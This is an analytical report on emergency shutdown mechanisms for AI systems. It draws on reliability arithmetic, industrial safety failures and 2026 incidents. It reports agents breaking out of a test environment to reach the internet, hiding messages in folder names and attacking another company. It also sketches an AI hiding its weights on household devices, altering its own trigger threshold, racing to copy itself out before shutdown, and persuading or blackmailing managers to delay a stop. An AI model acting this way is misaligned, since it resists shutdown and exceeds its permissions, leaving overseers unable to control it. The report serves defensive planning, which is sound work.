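| 2: widespread infrastructure shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

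Class 0 covers all of OpenAI's measures in July and probably the shutdown of the rented data centre in the Brown example. Gruetzemacher expects the jump to class 1 to be large, because an AI that has outgrown one data centre will probably have spread to many more than two or three.

Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real before class 2 measures are used against an adversary, since losing power, food supplies and medical care could affect billions of people. Under the threshold formula given earlier, that much confidence isn't always necessary. If the shutdown would do a tenth as much harm as the AI, the threshold is about 9 per cent. If both would do equal harm, it is 50 per cent. Very high confidence is necessary only if a false alarm would do much more harm than a miss, or if the shutdown would prevent little of the AI's harm. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that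 high confidence may be hard to obtain quickly.

The harm from a shutdown is also likely to grow as more services depend on AI. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), says that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown. This would reduce the harm, and leaders would be more likely to order a shutdown when it was needed if they expected to cope with it.

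It can be hard to tell during an incident whether it is accidental or adversarial. In July, the message board grew out of agents' separate attempts to complete their tasks, which looks like an accident. But the agents also searched for ways around each barrier, as an adversary would. A breaker designed for quick resets would have given them another chance to get around the barriers. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't explain how to tell the two kinds of incident apart, because he leaves detection and verification to future work.

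### Restarting too soon

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock". Something close to this happened at OpenAI. After the Artifactory outage, the company blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within a day, agents were back on the internet through a flaw OpenAI hadn't known about.

OpenAI had repaired the environment but continued to use the same models. Some of the agents ran on a model that had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Closing one route did not change the behaviour that led agents to look for another, so when they could no longer leave messages in files, they put them in folder names.

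An adversarial AI could also prepare for the restart. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among many household devices before people cut it off. A small program on these devices monitors the news for signs that the emergency is ending, then reassembles the model and starts it with instructions written in advance. The restored AI would be slow, but it could learn from its failed attempt.

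Leaving the containment in place indefinitely would prevent this, but would do enormous harm if public networks or power stayed cut off. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly as much confidence, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to existential. He suggests restarting data centres in a safe mode, with limited functions, until people have verified that the threat is gone.

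OpenAI restarted more cautiously after 20 July than it had on 7 July. It reviewed workloads one by one, restricted their network access and kept ExploitGym switched off.

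## How do last-resort triggers fail?

Shutdown equipment is idle almost all the time, so a fault can stay hidden until someone needs the equipment to work. AI's history is too short to show how often this happens. But oil rigs, rockets, chemical plants and stock exchanges have had automatic stops for decades, and some of those stops have failed in ways that a trigger for AI could too.

### Deepwater Horizon: a hidden fault and an incomplete stop

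On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and clamps for closing the well, sat on the seabed. Its blind shear ram had blades that could cut the drill pipe and seal the well. A dead-man switch was designed to close this ram if power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig all failed.

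The switch had two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, and could work with only one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes faults in both. In the blue pod, bad wiring probably produced a false signal that the rig's power and communications had failed. The pod then began monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure, and this monitoring drained its battery before the accident.

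In the yellow pod, someone had wired a valve so that its two magnetic coils worked against each other. The valve probably opened anyway, because a battery that powered one coil had also run down, so the other acted alone. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said the two failures "fortuitously cancelled each other out". If the battery had been charged, the dead-man switch would probably have failed.

Minutes before the last-resort trigger fired, the crew had closed a different ram and sealed the well around the drill pipe, which briefly stopped the flow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks this seal probably caused the pipe to buckle, by creating a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe. When the trigger fired, its ram closed, but the buckled pipe was off-centre, so the blades only punctured and partly cut it, and the damaged pipe let the oil flow again.

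A trigger for AI could also fire without stopping the system. Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so a server may keep running when someone switches off one circuit. Data-centre software often restarts a program on another machine if the first machine fails. It will do the same after a deliberate shutdown unless engineers have provided for one.

Proper tests would have exposed the wiring faults on the rig. The crew tested the blowout preventer every week, but the rules required tests only of the ram's low-pressure closing function, and the dead-man switch used a high-pressure one. A 2003 study for the American regulator had warned that dead-man systems had almost no diagnostics, and that the first sign of a broken one would be its "failure to operate when needed".

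After the accident, the oil industry adopted a standard test in which the crew cuts the power and the hydraulic supply and checks that the system responds. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that the faulty equipment could have passed this test while its batteries were still good. One working pod is enough to close the ram, so the crew sees the same result whether one or both pods work. The manufacturer's factory test is better because it checks each of the four electronic modules separately.

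Even the investigators' first tests were misleading, because their equipment powered both of the valve's coils when they tried to power one, and only one when they tried to power both. Earlier reports therefore wrongly concluded that the valve worked with both coils powered.

### How likely is a hidden fault?

Engineers call the chance that a safety device doesn't work when needed its probability of failure on demand. Suppose a device develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year and engineers test it every *T* years, repairing any fault they find. The chance of a new fault between two tests is about λ*T*, and on average the fault stays hidden for half the interval. The device therefore fails on demand with a probability of about

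λ*T* / 2.

If λ is 0.1, or one fault in ten years, the average chance of failure on demand is 5 per cent with yearly tests and 0.4 per cent with monthly tests. For comparison, a Norwegian guideline requires a blowout preventer to fail less than once in 100 attempts to seal around a pipe. It sets no such limit for cutting the pipe and sealing the well, which the dead-man switch had to do.

A second device helps a great deal if its faults are independent of the first one's. If engineers test both at the same time each year, the probability that both have failed is (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.3 per cent. This is slightly more than 5 per cent of 5 per cent, because both devices are most likely to be faulty just before the test. Testing them six months apart lowers the figure to 0.2 per cent.

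In practice, some faults affect both devices. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood, a bad software update or the same wiring mistake made twice. If 10 per cent of faults are shared, the pair fails with a probability of

(0.9 × λ*T*)² / 3 + 0.1 × λ*T* / 2,

which is about 0.8 per cent with yearly tests. Most of this comes from the shared faults, so a third device of the same kind adds little.

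| Arrangement | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 5% | 0.4% |
| Two devices, all faults independent | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| Two devices, 10% of faults shared | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Three devices, 10% of faults shared | 0.5% | 0.04% |

These figures assume that a test finds every fault. Suppose a monthly test finds only 80 per cent of a device's faults, and the rest stay hidden until engineers replace the device after five years. The faults the test can find contribute 0.3 per cent to the probability of failure, and those it misses contribute 5 per cent. This makes the device slightly less reliable than one that gets a complete test once a year. Frequent tests of the wrong function, like those on Deepwater Horizon, can therefore give false confidence.

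### Starship: a stop that came too late

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX lost control of its Starship rocket during a test flight. According to Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight*, the company said that fires in the booster had cut the connection to the main flight computer. A separate, automatic safety system still issued a command to destroy the rocket. But the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), wrote to SpaceX that the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay".

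Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, put the delay at about 40 seconds according to Insurance Journal (2023), and at nearly a minute according to Fortune (2023). Insurance Journal describes the command as late, which would suggest slow detection. The FAA's letter is better evidence, and it places the delay after the command. The safety system had detected the loss of control and responded, but the actuator was too slow.

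In the small firm's example, the actuator was a power switch that took one minute. In another 40 seconds, an agent on a one-gigabit connection could send 5 more gigabytes, and an agent making 100 requests a second could make 4,000 more. Execution can take far longer, as in OpenAI's ten-day shutdown in July.

Planners can calculate detection and decision times from logs and rotas, but someone has to time execution on the real equipment to know how long it takes. SpaceX had to make 63 corrections before the next flight, which according to the FAA included further analysis and testing of the safety system.

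### Triton: an attack on the safety device

Chemical plants have safety controllers that shut a process down when, for example, pressure passes a limit. Common designs are fail-safe, meaning that a loss of power or signal also shuts the process down. In 2017, as Perez recounts, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant discovered malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram these controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

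Fail-safe design offers little protection against an attack that reprograms the controller. It is meant for a controller that breaks or loses power, and a reprogrammed one does neither. If the new program never orders a shutdown, the pressure can pass the limit without any response.

The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The controllers compared the programs on their redundant processors, found a mismatch and shut down, which revealed the attackers' mistake. A more careful attacker might have avoided the mismatch.

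An AI agent with access to its own trigger could make an equally small change. The small firm's rule required five high readings in a row. If an agent changed the five to 500, the trigger would still run, send heartbeats and report no errors. The firm could catch this by regularly comparing the installed rule with a copy on a machine the agent can't reach. It could also use a trigger with no reprogrammable parts, but then it couldn't easily correct a mistake in the rule.

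### What an adversary does to the arithmetic

The formula λ*T*/2 describes random faults that occur regardless of when the device is needed, but an adversary can choose when to act. For a device with yearly tests, the chance of a hidden fault rises to about 10 per cent just before the next test, twice the average. For two independent devices, the chance that both are faulty rises to about 1 per cent, from an average of 0.3 per cent. An agent that could read the devices' status reports might do better still by waiting until both were faulty.

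An adversary can also search for a weakness the devices share. Let *a* be the probability that it finds one and can exploit it. Two devices with yearly tests and 10 per cent of faults shared then fail with a probability of about

*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.8%.

If *a* is 5 per cent, the pair fails 5.7 per cent of the time, so it is no more reliable than a single device that faces only random faults. If *a* is 50 per cent, the pair fails about half the time, and adding more devices with the same weakness doesn't help.

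Nobody has measured *a* for a shutdown trigger, but a recent test suggests that it could be high if both devices depend on an ordinary computer network. On 1 December 2026, Britain's government-run AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through threat modelling and a security review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in.

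The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face, never compromised it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

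This was easier than an attack on a well-defended company because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The extra access makes it hard to tell how often they would have got in from outside. That uncertainty matters less for an agent that already works inside a company's network, as many do.

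The lack of safeguards is also realistic for a last-resort trigger, which exists for cases in which training and filters have failed. The lack of defenders is a greater limitation, because an alert team might notice an intruder within five hours and disconnect it. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 12 successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent.

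Even that rate would be far too high for anyone relying on a software trigger. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. But the test involved only networked computers, so it gives no reason to doubt a hand-operated breaker.

### China's circuit breaker: a trigger that hastened the danger

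On 1 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7 per cent. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, after only about a quarter of an hour of actual trading. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

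The regulator said that the breaker had pulled prices towards its limits, which economists call a magnet effect. When the index is down by 4 per cent, an investor who may want to sell later that day has a reason to sell at once, because the market may soon close. These sales push the index closer to the limit, which gives other investors the same reason. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so the pressure to sell was even greater.

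Investors were already worried about China's economy and currency, so nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the breaker. But the gap between the limits probably mattered. American exchanges halt trading when prices fall by 7, 13 and 20 per cent. In March 2020, prices there reached the first limit on four days but never reached the second. American markets also differ from China's in many other ways.

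An AI agent that has information about its trigger might also hurry to finish what it is doing before the shutdown. Suppose the small firm's provider sends a warning 15 minutes before it cuts the power, and the agent can read it. The agent can send 112 of its 140 gigabytes of weights over a one-gigabit connection in that time, and it could send all of them if it had started four minutes before the warning. The first step of a graduated response should therefore come without notice and limit what the agent can do, for example by cutting its outgoing connection.

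A sudden stop is dangerous in some settings, though. Perez explains that abruptly halting a chemical plant may release heat, pressure or toxic material that the running process keeps under control. Trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. If an AI agent controls such a plant, the operators need to stop the agent at once but the plant slowly. They can do both only if a separate control system is ready to take over the plant when the agent stops.

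### Perez's six scenarios

Perez sets out six scenarios in which a stop fails. The last column of the table matches each with a real case.

| Scenario | Why the stop fails | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations | The agent is too fast, and completed trades are hard to undo | Starship's late break-up |
| An agent lets an oven overheat while only a child is at home | The person present has no permission to stop it | Hugging Face in July 2026, which could lock the agents out but not shut them down |
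| An agent diverts electricity from the plants that supply a country's drinking water | Stopping the agent doesn't bring the water back | Deepwater Horizon, where the dead-man switch fired after the explosion |
| A system gets around a safeguard and uses a dangerous ability to cause a catastrophe | Evidence is scarce, and the system may resist | Triton, which attacked the safety controllers themselves |
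| An assistant drifts away from its task in small, reasonable steps | No single step seems to justify a stop | The growth of the message board at OpenAI from May 2026 |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach | The stop is available and required, but the pilot doesn't use it | OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 to let the test run |

The drinking-water scenario has already happened without AI. In September 2026, a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. So a plan to shut down an agent that controls such a service has to include a way to supply people until the service recovers.

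Drift may be easier to catch than the scenario suggests. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. This gives an automatic trigger time to act, but a fast agent may take four steps before a person reads the alert.

The most common of the six failures may be that people don't use a stop that is available. Pilots are supposed to break off an unstable approach and try again, but they do so only about 3 per cent of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

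The industrial cases include two kinds of failure that are missing from the list of scenarios. The blue pod had been broken for months, and China's circuit breaker brought the danger closer. Engineers can address both problems before an emergency, by testing the device and changing the trigger's limits, without having to predict what an AI system will try.

### Keeping the safeguards apart

The shared faults in the reliability formula are a reason to use two different kinds of device instead of two copies of the same one. If this reduces the proportion of faults that are shared from 10 to 2 per cent, the probability that both devices fail drops from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent with yearly tests. The gain against an adversary could be much larger, because a method that defeats one device may not work against the other.

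The small firm, for example, could rely on its cloud provider's remote power switch and a breaker that someone in the building trips by hand. The two should use separate networks, passwords and suppliers. They still share a weakness if the person at the breaker waits for permission through the company chat and the agent controls that chat.

Different people should also maintain the two devices. If one person maintains both, a technician who misunderstands a wiring diagram may repeat the mistake on each device, and an agent that deceives the administrator could disable both. Separate maintenance costs more and makes coordination harder. A small firm may have only one administrator, in which case the second device should belong to the provider.

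### Testing the whole chain

A useful test runs from the signal until the system has actually stopped. The Deepwater Horizon case suggests testing each channel with the others switched off, because a working channel can hide a broken one. Testers should time each step and hold some tests at night or on a holiday, without warning the staff who must respond.

Full tests can do damage. Cutting a drill pipe can harm the ram's blades, so the oil industry doesn't regularly test that function. Cutting all power to a data centre, including its backup supply, can destroy work and equipment. Operators could instead test one rack every month and a whole room once a year, when customers have moved their work elsewhere. They would still have to allow for faults that appear only at full scale, such as a control network that can't handle thousands of stop commands at once.

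A trigger that has passed every test may still fail when it is needed. Engineers need about 300 successful tests in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that a trigger fails less than 1 per cent of the time. At one test a month, that takes 25 years. Operators with identical equipment could shorten this by pooling their results, but even 300 successes on a cooperative system wouldn't show that the trigger works on one that resists.

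To find that out, testers would have to give an agent the task of keeping itself running in a closed environment with a copy of the trigger. Such tests carry a risk, because Perez cites work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that a system that learns by trial and reward can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid or seek them. Developers should therefore keep the tests, and the logs and reports that describe how the trigger works, out of the agent's training.

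The staff need practice too. Perez describes a man who became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, people walked past without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign caused the faster response, but a drill would at least teach staff where the switch is and that they may use it.

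### Confirming the stop and restarting

Evidence that a system has stopped should come from equipment that isn't part of the trigger. On Deepwater Horizon, a signal that the ram had received its command would have been accurate even though the well was still open. Operators of an AI system should search for copies and also watch their own power and network meters for several hours, in case data-centre software restarts the program elsewhere.

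The conditions for restarting should be written down before the trigger fires, because a stopped service loses money every hour and the pressure to resume is strong. At a minimum, someone should have found the cause, tested the repair and rechecked the trigger, which is easy to forget. American rules require drilling companies to bring a blowout preventer to the surface, inspect it and pressure-test it after its ram has cut a pipe in an emergency. A shutdown trigger for AI may need similar checks, since an agent that has seen it work has information about how to avoid it next time.

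### Has anyone tested such a stop?

No developer or government appears to have published a live test of a last-resort shutdown on a leading AI model, though some may have run such tests privately. According to Perez, none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. A review of 30 AI agents on the market found that 25 of their developers disclosed no internal safety test results and published almost nothing about how to stop the agents.

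Published work covers only parts of the problem. OpenAI has run its newer monitoring on old records, which tests detection but not shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology has held crisis simulations, which test decision-making but not equipment. Deochake's heartbeat experiment cut off live agents, but on a small scale and only from the services they used.

Real emergencies also provide some evidence. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of a method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Access returned in stages until 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the bypass method.

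The episode shows that a developer can close a very large service at short notice and reopen it under conditions. But Anthropic's ordinary controls were working and the models didn't resist. Closing a service to customers also doesn't stop the copies a developer runs for its own research, and copies of that kind attacked Hugging Face a month later.

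## Would those who promised to stop keep the promise?

Anthropic withdrew its two models in June because the government ordered it to. Most shutdown commitments are not backed by such an order, so the people who made the promise must carry it out themselves, when they stand to lose a great deal by doing so and can probably find a respectable reason to wait.

### Why a sound promise looks wrong on the day

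Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the people who made it prefer something else when the time comes to carry it out, even though they have learned nothing that should change their minds.

In the earlier example of a service shutdown, the alarm had an 8.3 per cent chance of being real and a miss would cost $2 billion. Stopping was justified because it would cost $92 million on average, while carrying on would cost $165 million. Suppose the managers give a later loss only half the weight of an immediate one, as people do when they put off going to the dentist. When they write the promise, both losses are in the future, so both count half.

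| When the managers compare | Weight of stopping | Weight of carrying on | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ahead | $46 million | $83 million | Stop |
| On the day of the alarm | $92 million | $83 million | Carry on |

The danger is the same in both rows. But when it is time to shut the system down, the losses from stopping are immediate, while the damage from a runaway system would come later, if at all.

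Even perfectly patient managers have a reason to break the promise if the firm benefits from it before having to stop. Suppose customers give the firm an extra $30 million of business a year because it has promised to stop, an alarm comes one year in ten, and the firm would bear only a quarter of the $2 billion loss. When the alarm comes, carrying on costs the firm about $41 million on average, which is $51 million less than stopping. Averaged over all years, keeping the promise costs only about $5 million a year, so the firm would gain if customers believed it. But customers who do this calculation won't believe the promise unless something binds the firm to keep it.

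Ambiguous evidence lets managers break a promise without admitting it, even to themselves. If they put the chance that an alarm is real at 4 per cent instead of 8, their estimate falls just below the 4.8 per cent threshold, and they can carry on and sincerely maintain that the condition was never met. The OpenAI responders who let a test continue on 27 June also had a plausible reading of the evidence.

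Anthropic (2026) describes a similar difficulty with its thresholds for dangerous abilities. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but adding a filter is easier than shutting a system down.

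### Ways to bind oneself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. A firm can similarly make it harder to back out of a promise to stop by automating the shutdown, handing the decision to someone else, accepting a penalty for not stopping, or making the promise public.

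If the firm connects the alarm directly to the power switch, nobody needs the courage to act. But whoever installed the connection can usually remove it. The firm could let managers tighten the trigger immediately but make them wait 30 days for any loosening to take effect, so that they could still change their minds, but not during the emergency.

Many governments leave interest rates to an independent central bank because ministers are tempted to cut them before an election. A firm could likewise leave the shutdown decision to someone who loses no revenue from it, though that person may stop the system too readily. Anthropic has kept most such decisions inside the company. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to act on it. The assessment needs approval from the board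 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing the system's risks with those of other developers' systems.

Schelling later described a clinic in Denver where people being treated for cocaine addiction could write a letter confessing to it. If a test found the drug, the clinic would mail the letter, for example to a doctor's licensing board. A firm could similarly deposit money that it would lose if it ignored an alarm. In the table above, the deposit would have to exceed $9 million if the firm would lose it at once, but $18 million if the firm would lose it only after a long lawsuit, because the managers would give the delayed loss half weight. The patient firm saves $51 million by breaking its promise, so its deposit would have to exceed that amount.

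A public promise puts a company's reputation at stake only if outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had undone part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model exploited flaws in its scoring, and had frozen some training environments in April. It had announced neither step at the time. If outsiders can't see when a company stops, they also can't tell when it has broken a promise to do so.

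### Perimeter

The Soviet Union partly automated its promise of nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Engineers tested it in 1984, and it went on duty in 1985. A command rocket would fly over the country and send launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

Much of the public detail about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). By these accounts, the system worked only if leaders activated it during a crisis. It then checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for working links to the military command. If it detected explosions but no working links, it passed the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

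Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system that would launch missiles without a human decision, but Hoffman reports that they rejected it. In the popular legend, Perimeter is such a system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders can't check how the present version works.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could activate it and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on the leader surviving. An automatic stop could similarly let an AI company's managers wait when an alarm is weak, but it could also make them more willing to run a dangerous system. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, it did little to deter an attack, which is the usual purpose of such a threat.

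A mistaken Soviet launch would have killed millions of people, and nobody could have called the missiles back. But an AI trigger that fires by mistake halts a machine, which people can usually restart. The Soviet planners' reasons for leaving the last step to people therefore matter little for pausing a test run, though they matter more for shutting down an AI that controls a power grid.

### What AI companies have promised

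At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. The leading developers' own frameworks contain narrower versions of this promise. The table draws on Perez for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Company | What it has promised | Condition |
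|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To delay development and deployment | It has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safety measures |
| OpenAI | To halt further development | A model reaches a "Critical" level of ability and the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | To withhold deployment | The risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable |

Anthropic's promise covers only models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model could attack another company, as OpenAI's models did in July, without meeting either condition. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to pause in them.

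These promises all concern whether a company trains or releases a model. Their wording supports Perez's finding that none of the three frameworks covers halting a running model. OpenAI's framework relies on containing a misaligned model, such as by restricting its permissions, and does not cover interrupting it.

But all three companies have also signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which they promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks, including loss of control, are unacceptable. Each company judges for itself what is acceptable, and withdrawing a model from the market doesn't stop copies running inside the company. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does apply to running systems, although it is not part of the company's framework. In August, OpenAI also paused internal work with its Astra model where that work didn't meet new security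 requirements, while development continued. So Perez's finding holds for the frameworks, but it doesn't mean that developers never promise to stop a running system or never stop one.

A company can keep a promise to pause development while breaking a promise to stop a running system, or the reverse. Pausing development postpones a future product. The company has weeks to decide, its existing customers lose nothing, and no system has to be forced to halt. To stop a running system, it may have to act within minutes, cut off customers and overcome the system's resistance. Pausing all training on 8 July would not have stopped the ExploitGym agents, because they were running in a test rather than in training.

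Much of the recent debate has been about AI development. In July, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to control the pace of automated AI development. Perez points out that such proposals don't settle how anyone would stop a system that is already running.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote in its first policy, from 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this with its current approach, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

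Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and can no longer do safety research at the leading edge. It also cites ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company can meet alone. Semafor reports that a board member contrasted the more flexible approach with that of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

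The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version of the policy had limited this exception to an extreme emergency. They also describe a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force the company into a costly pause.

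Williams and Freund still worry that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a fixed limit can justify one small increase in risk after another. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI developer worthless.

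On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They note that the company didn't lower its existing safeguards and now publishes regular risk reports, including on some models it uses only internally. But the company still largely evaluates itself.

The change fits the theory of time inconsistency, since Anthropic loosened the promise as the costly thresholds came closer. It also fits Anthropic's own explanation that it had learned which promises were unworkable. Later revisions tightened the policy in some ways. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July. Its board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, so the company can still release itself from its promises.

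The collective action argument is much weaker for a system that is already out of control. A company that pauses development for a year could fall behind its competitors, but one that stops a single runaway system might lose days or weeks. Competitors also gain little from letting their own runaway systems continue. A company could therefore accept everything Anthropic says about unilateral pauses and still promise unconditionally to stop a system it can no longer control.

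### A delay without a trigger

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to allow more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

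The November delay is evidence that Anthropic will make a real sacrifice for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company would carry out a shutdown, because Anthropic chose the date itself and no customer lost a running service. In September, after earlier slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The November delay was also ad hoc, because no published condition required it.

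Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. A fixed number of days leaves less room for interpretation than a judgement about risk, and someone with access to the company's records could check whether it waited. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could notice a broken promise, but observing a company doesn't give them authority to stop anything.

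### Pressure on the people who decide

Colgan and colleagues list commercial and legal concerns among the reasons a developer might refuse to act. Customers can add to the pressure, since a customer that depends on a system has an obvious reason to object to its shutdown. Engadget reported Anthropic's February change in the context of a pressure campaign by the Pentagon, where an official had said that the military needed the company. Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention the campaign, so it may have played no part.

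A capable AI system could take advantage of all this. It would only have to persuade managers to look at the logs for another hour, without convincing them that it was harmless. It could use arguments that honest colleagues also make, such as that the evidence is thin or that hospitals depend on the service. Managers who already want to avoid the loss from a shutdown would be easy to persuade. The system could also give each manager a different false reason to wait, or threaten to reveal something embarrassing.

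A stop is much more likely to go ahead if any one manager can order it than if several must agree. Suppose the system has a 20 per cent chance of talking any one manager out of a stop, independently of the others. If three managers must all agree, the stop goes ahead only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the time. If any one of them can order it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. This also leads to more false stops, because any of the three can order one by mistake. Restarting should require all three to agree, so that the system would have to persuade every one of them.

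Schelling's argument about giving up options also applies to resisting threats. A robber gains nothing by threatening a bank clerk who can't open the safe, which is why some banks fit time locks and put up signs about them. An AI system has less reason to blackmail a manager who can't cancel an automatic stop. It may still threaten whoever can change the trigger's settings, or attack the trigger itself. Managers who still decide whether to stop the system shouldn't communicate with it during an alarm or rely on summaries it has written.

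### Should people keep the last word?

The best-known example in favor of human discretion is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983, a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov judged that a real attack would involve many more, and he correctly reported a false alarm. A rule requiring officers to pass on every such warning as genuine could have contributed to a nuclear war.

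People can also recognise situations that rule-makers didn't foresee. An attacker might trip the trigger deliberately to shut down a competitor's service, or an alarm might come while surgeons are relying on the system. Anthropic abandoned detailed lists of future safeguards partly because it found them too rigid. A company that has committed to a badly chosen condition may have to do harm to keep its promise.

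However, discretion is slow, and it lets managers' short-term interests and the AI's arguments influence the decision. Petrov's case also supports automatic AI stops better than it first appears. His judgement led to inaction, which was the safe choice. When an AI system may be out of control, inaction leaves it running, and the safe choice is usually to halt it. So although his example is a good reason not to automate an irreversible attack, it does little to justify requiring human approval before pausing a program.

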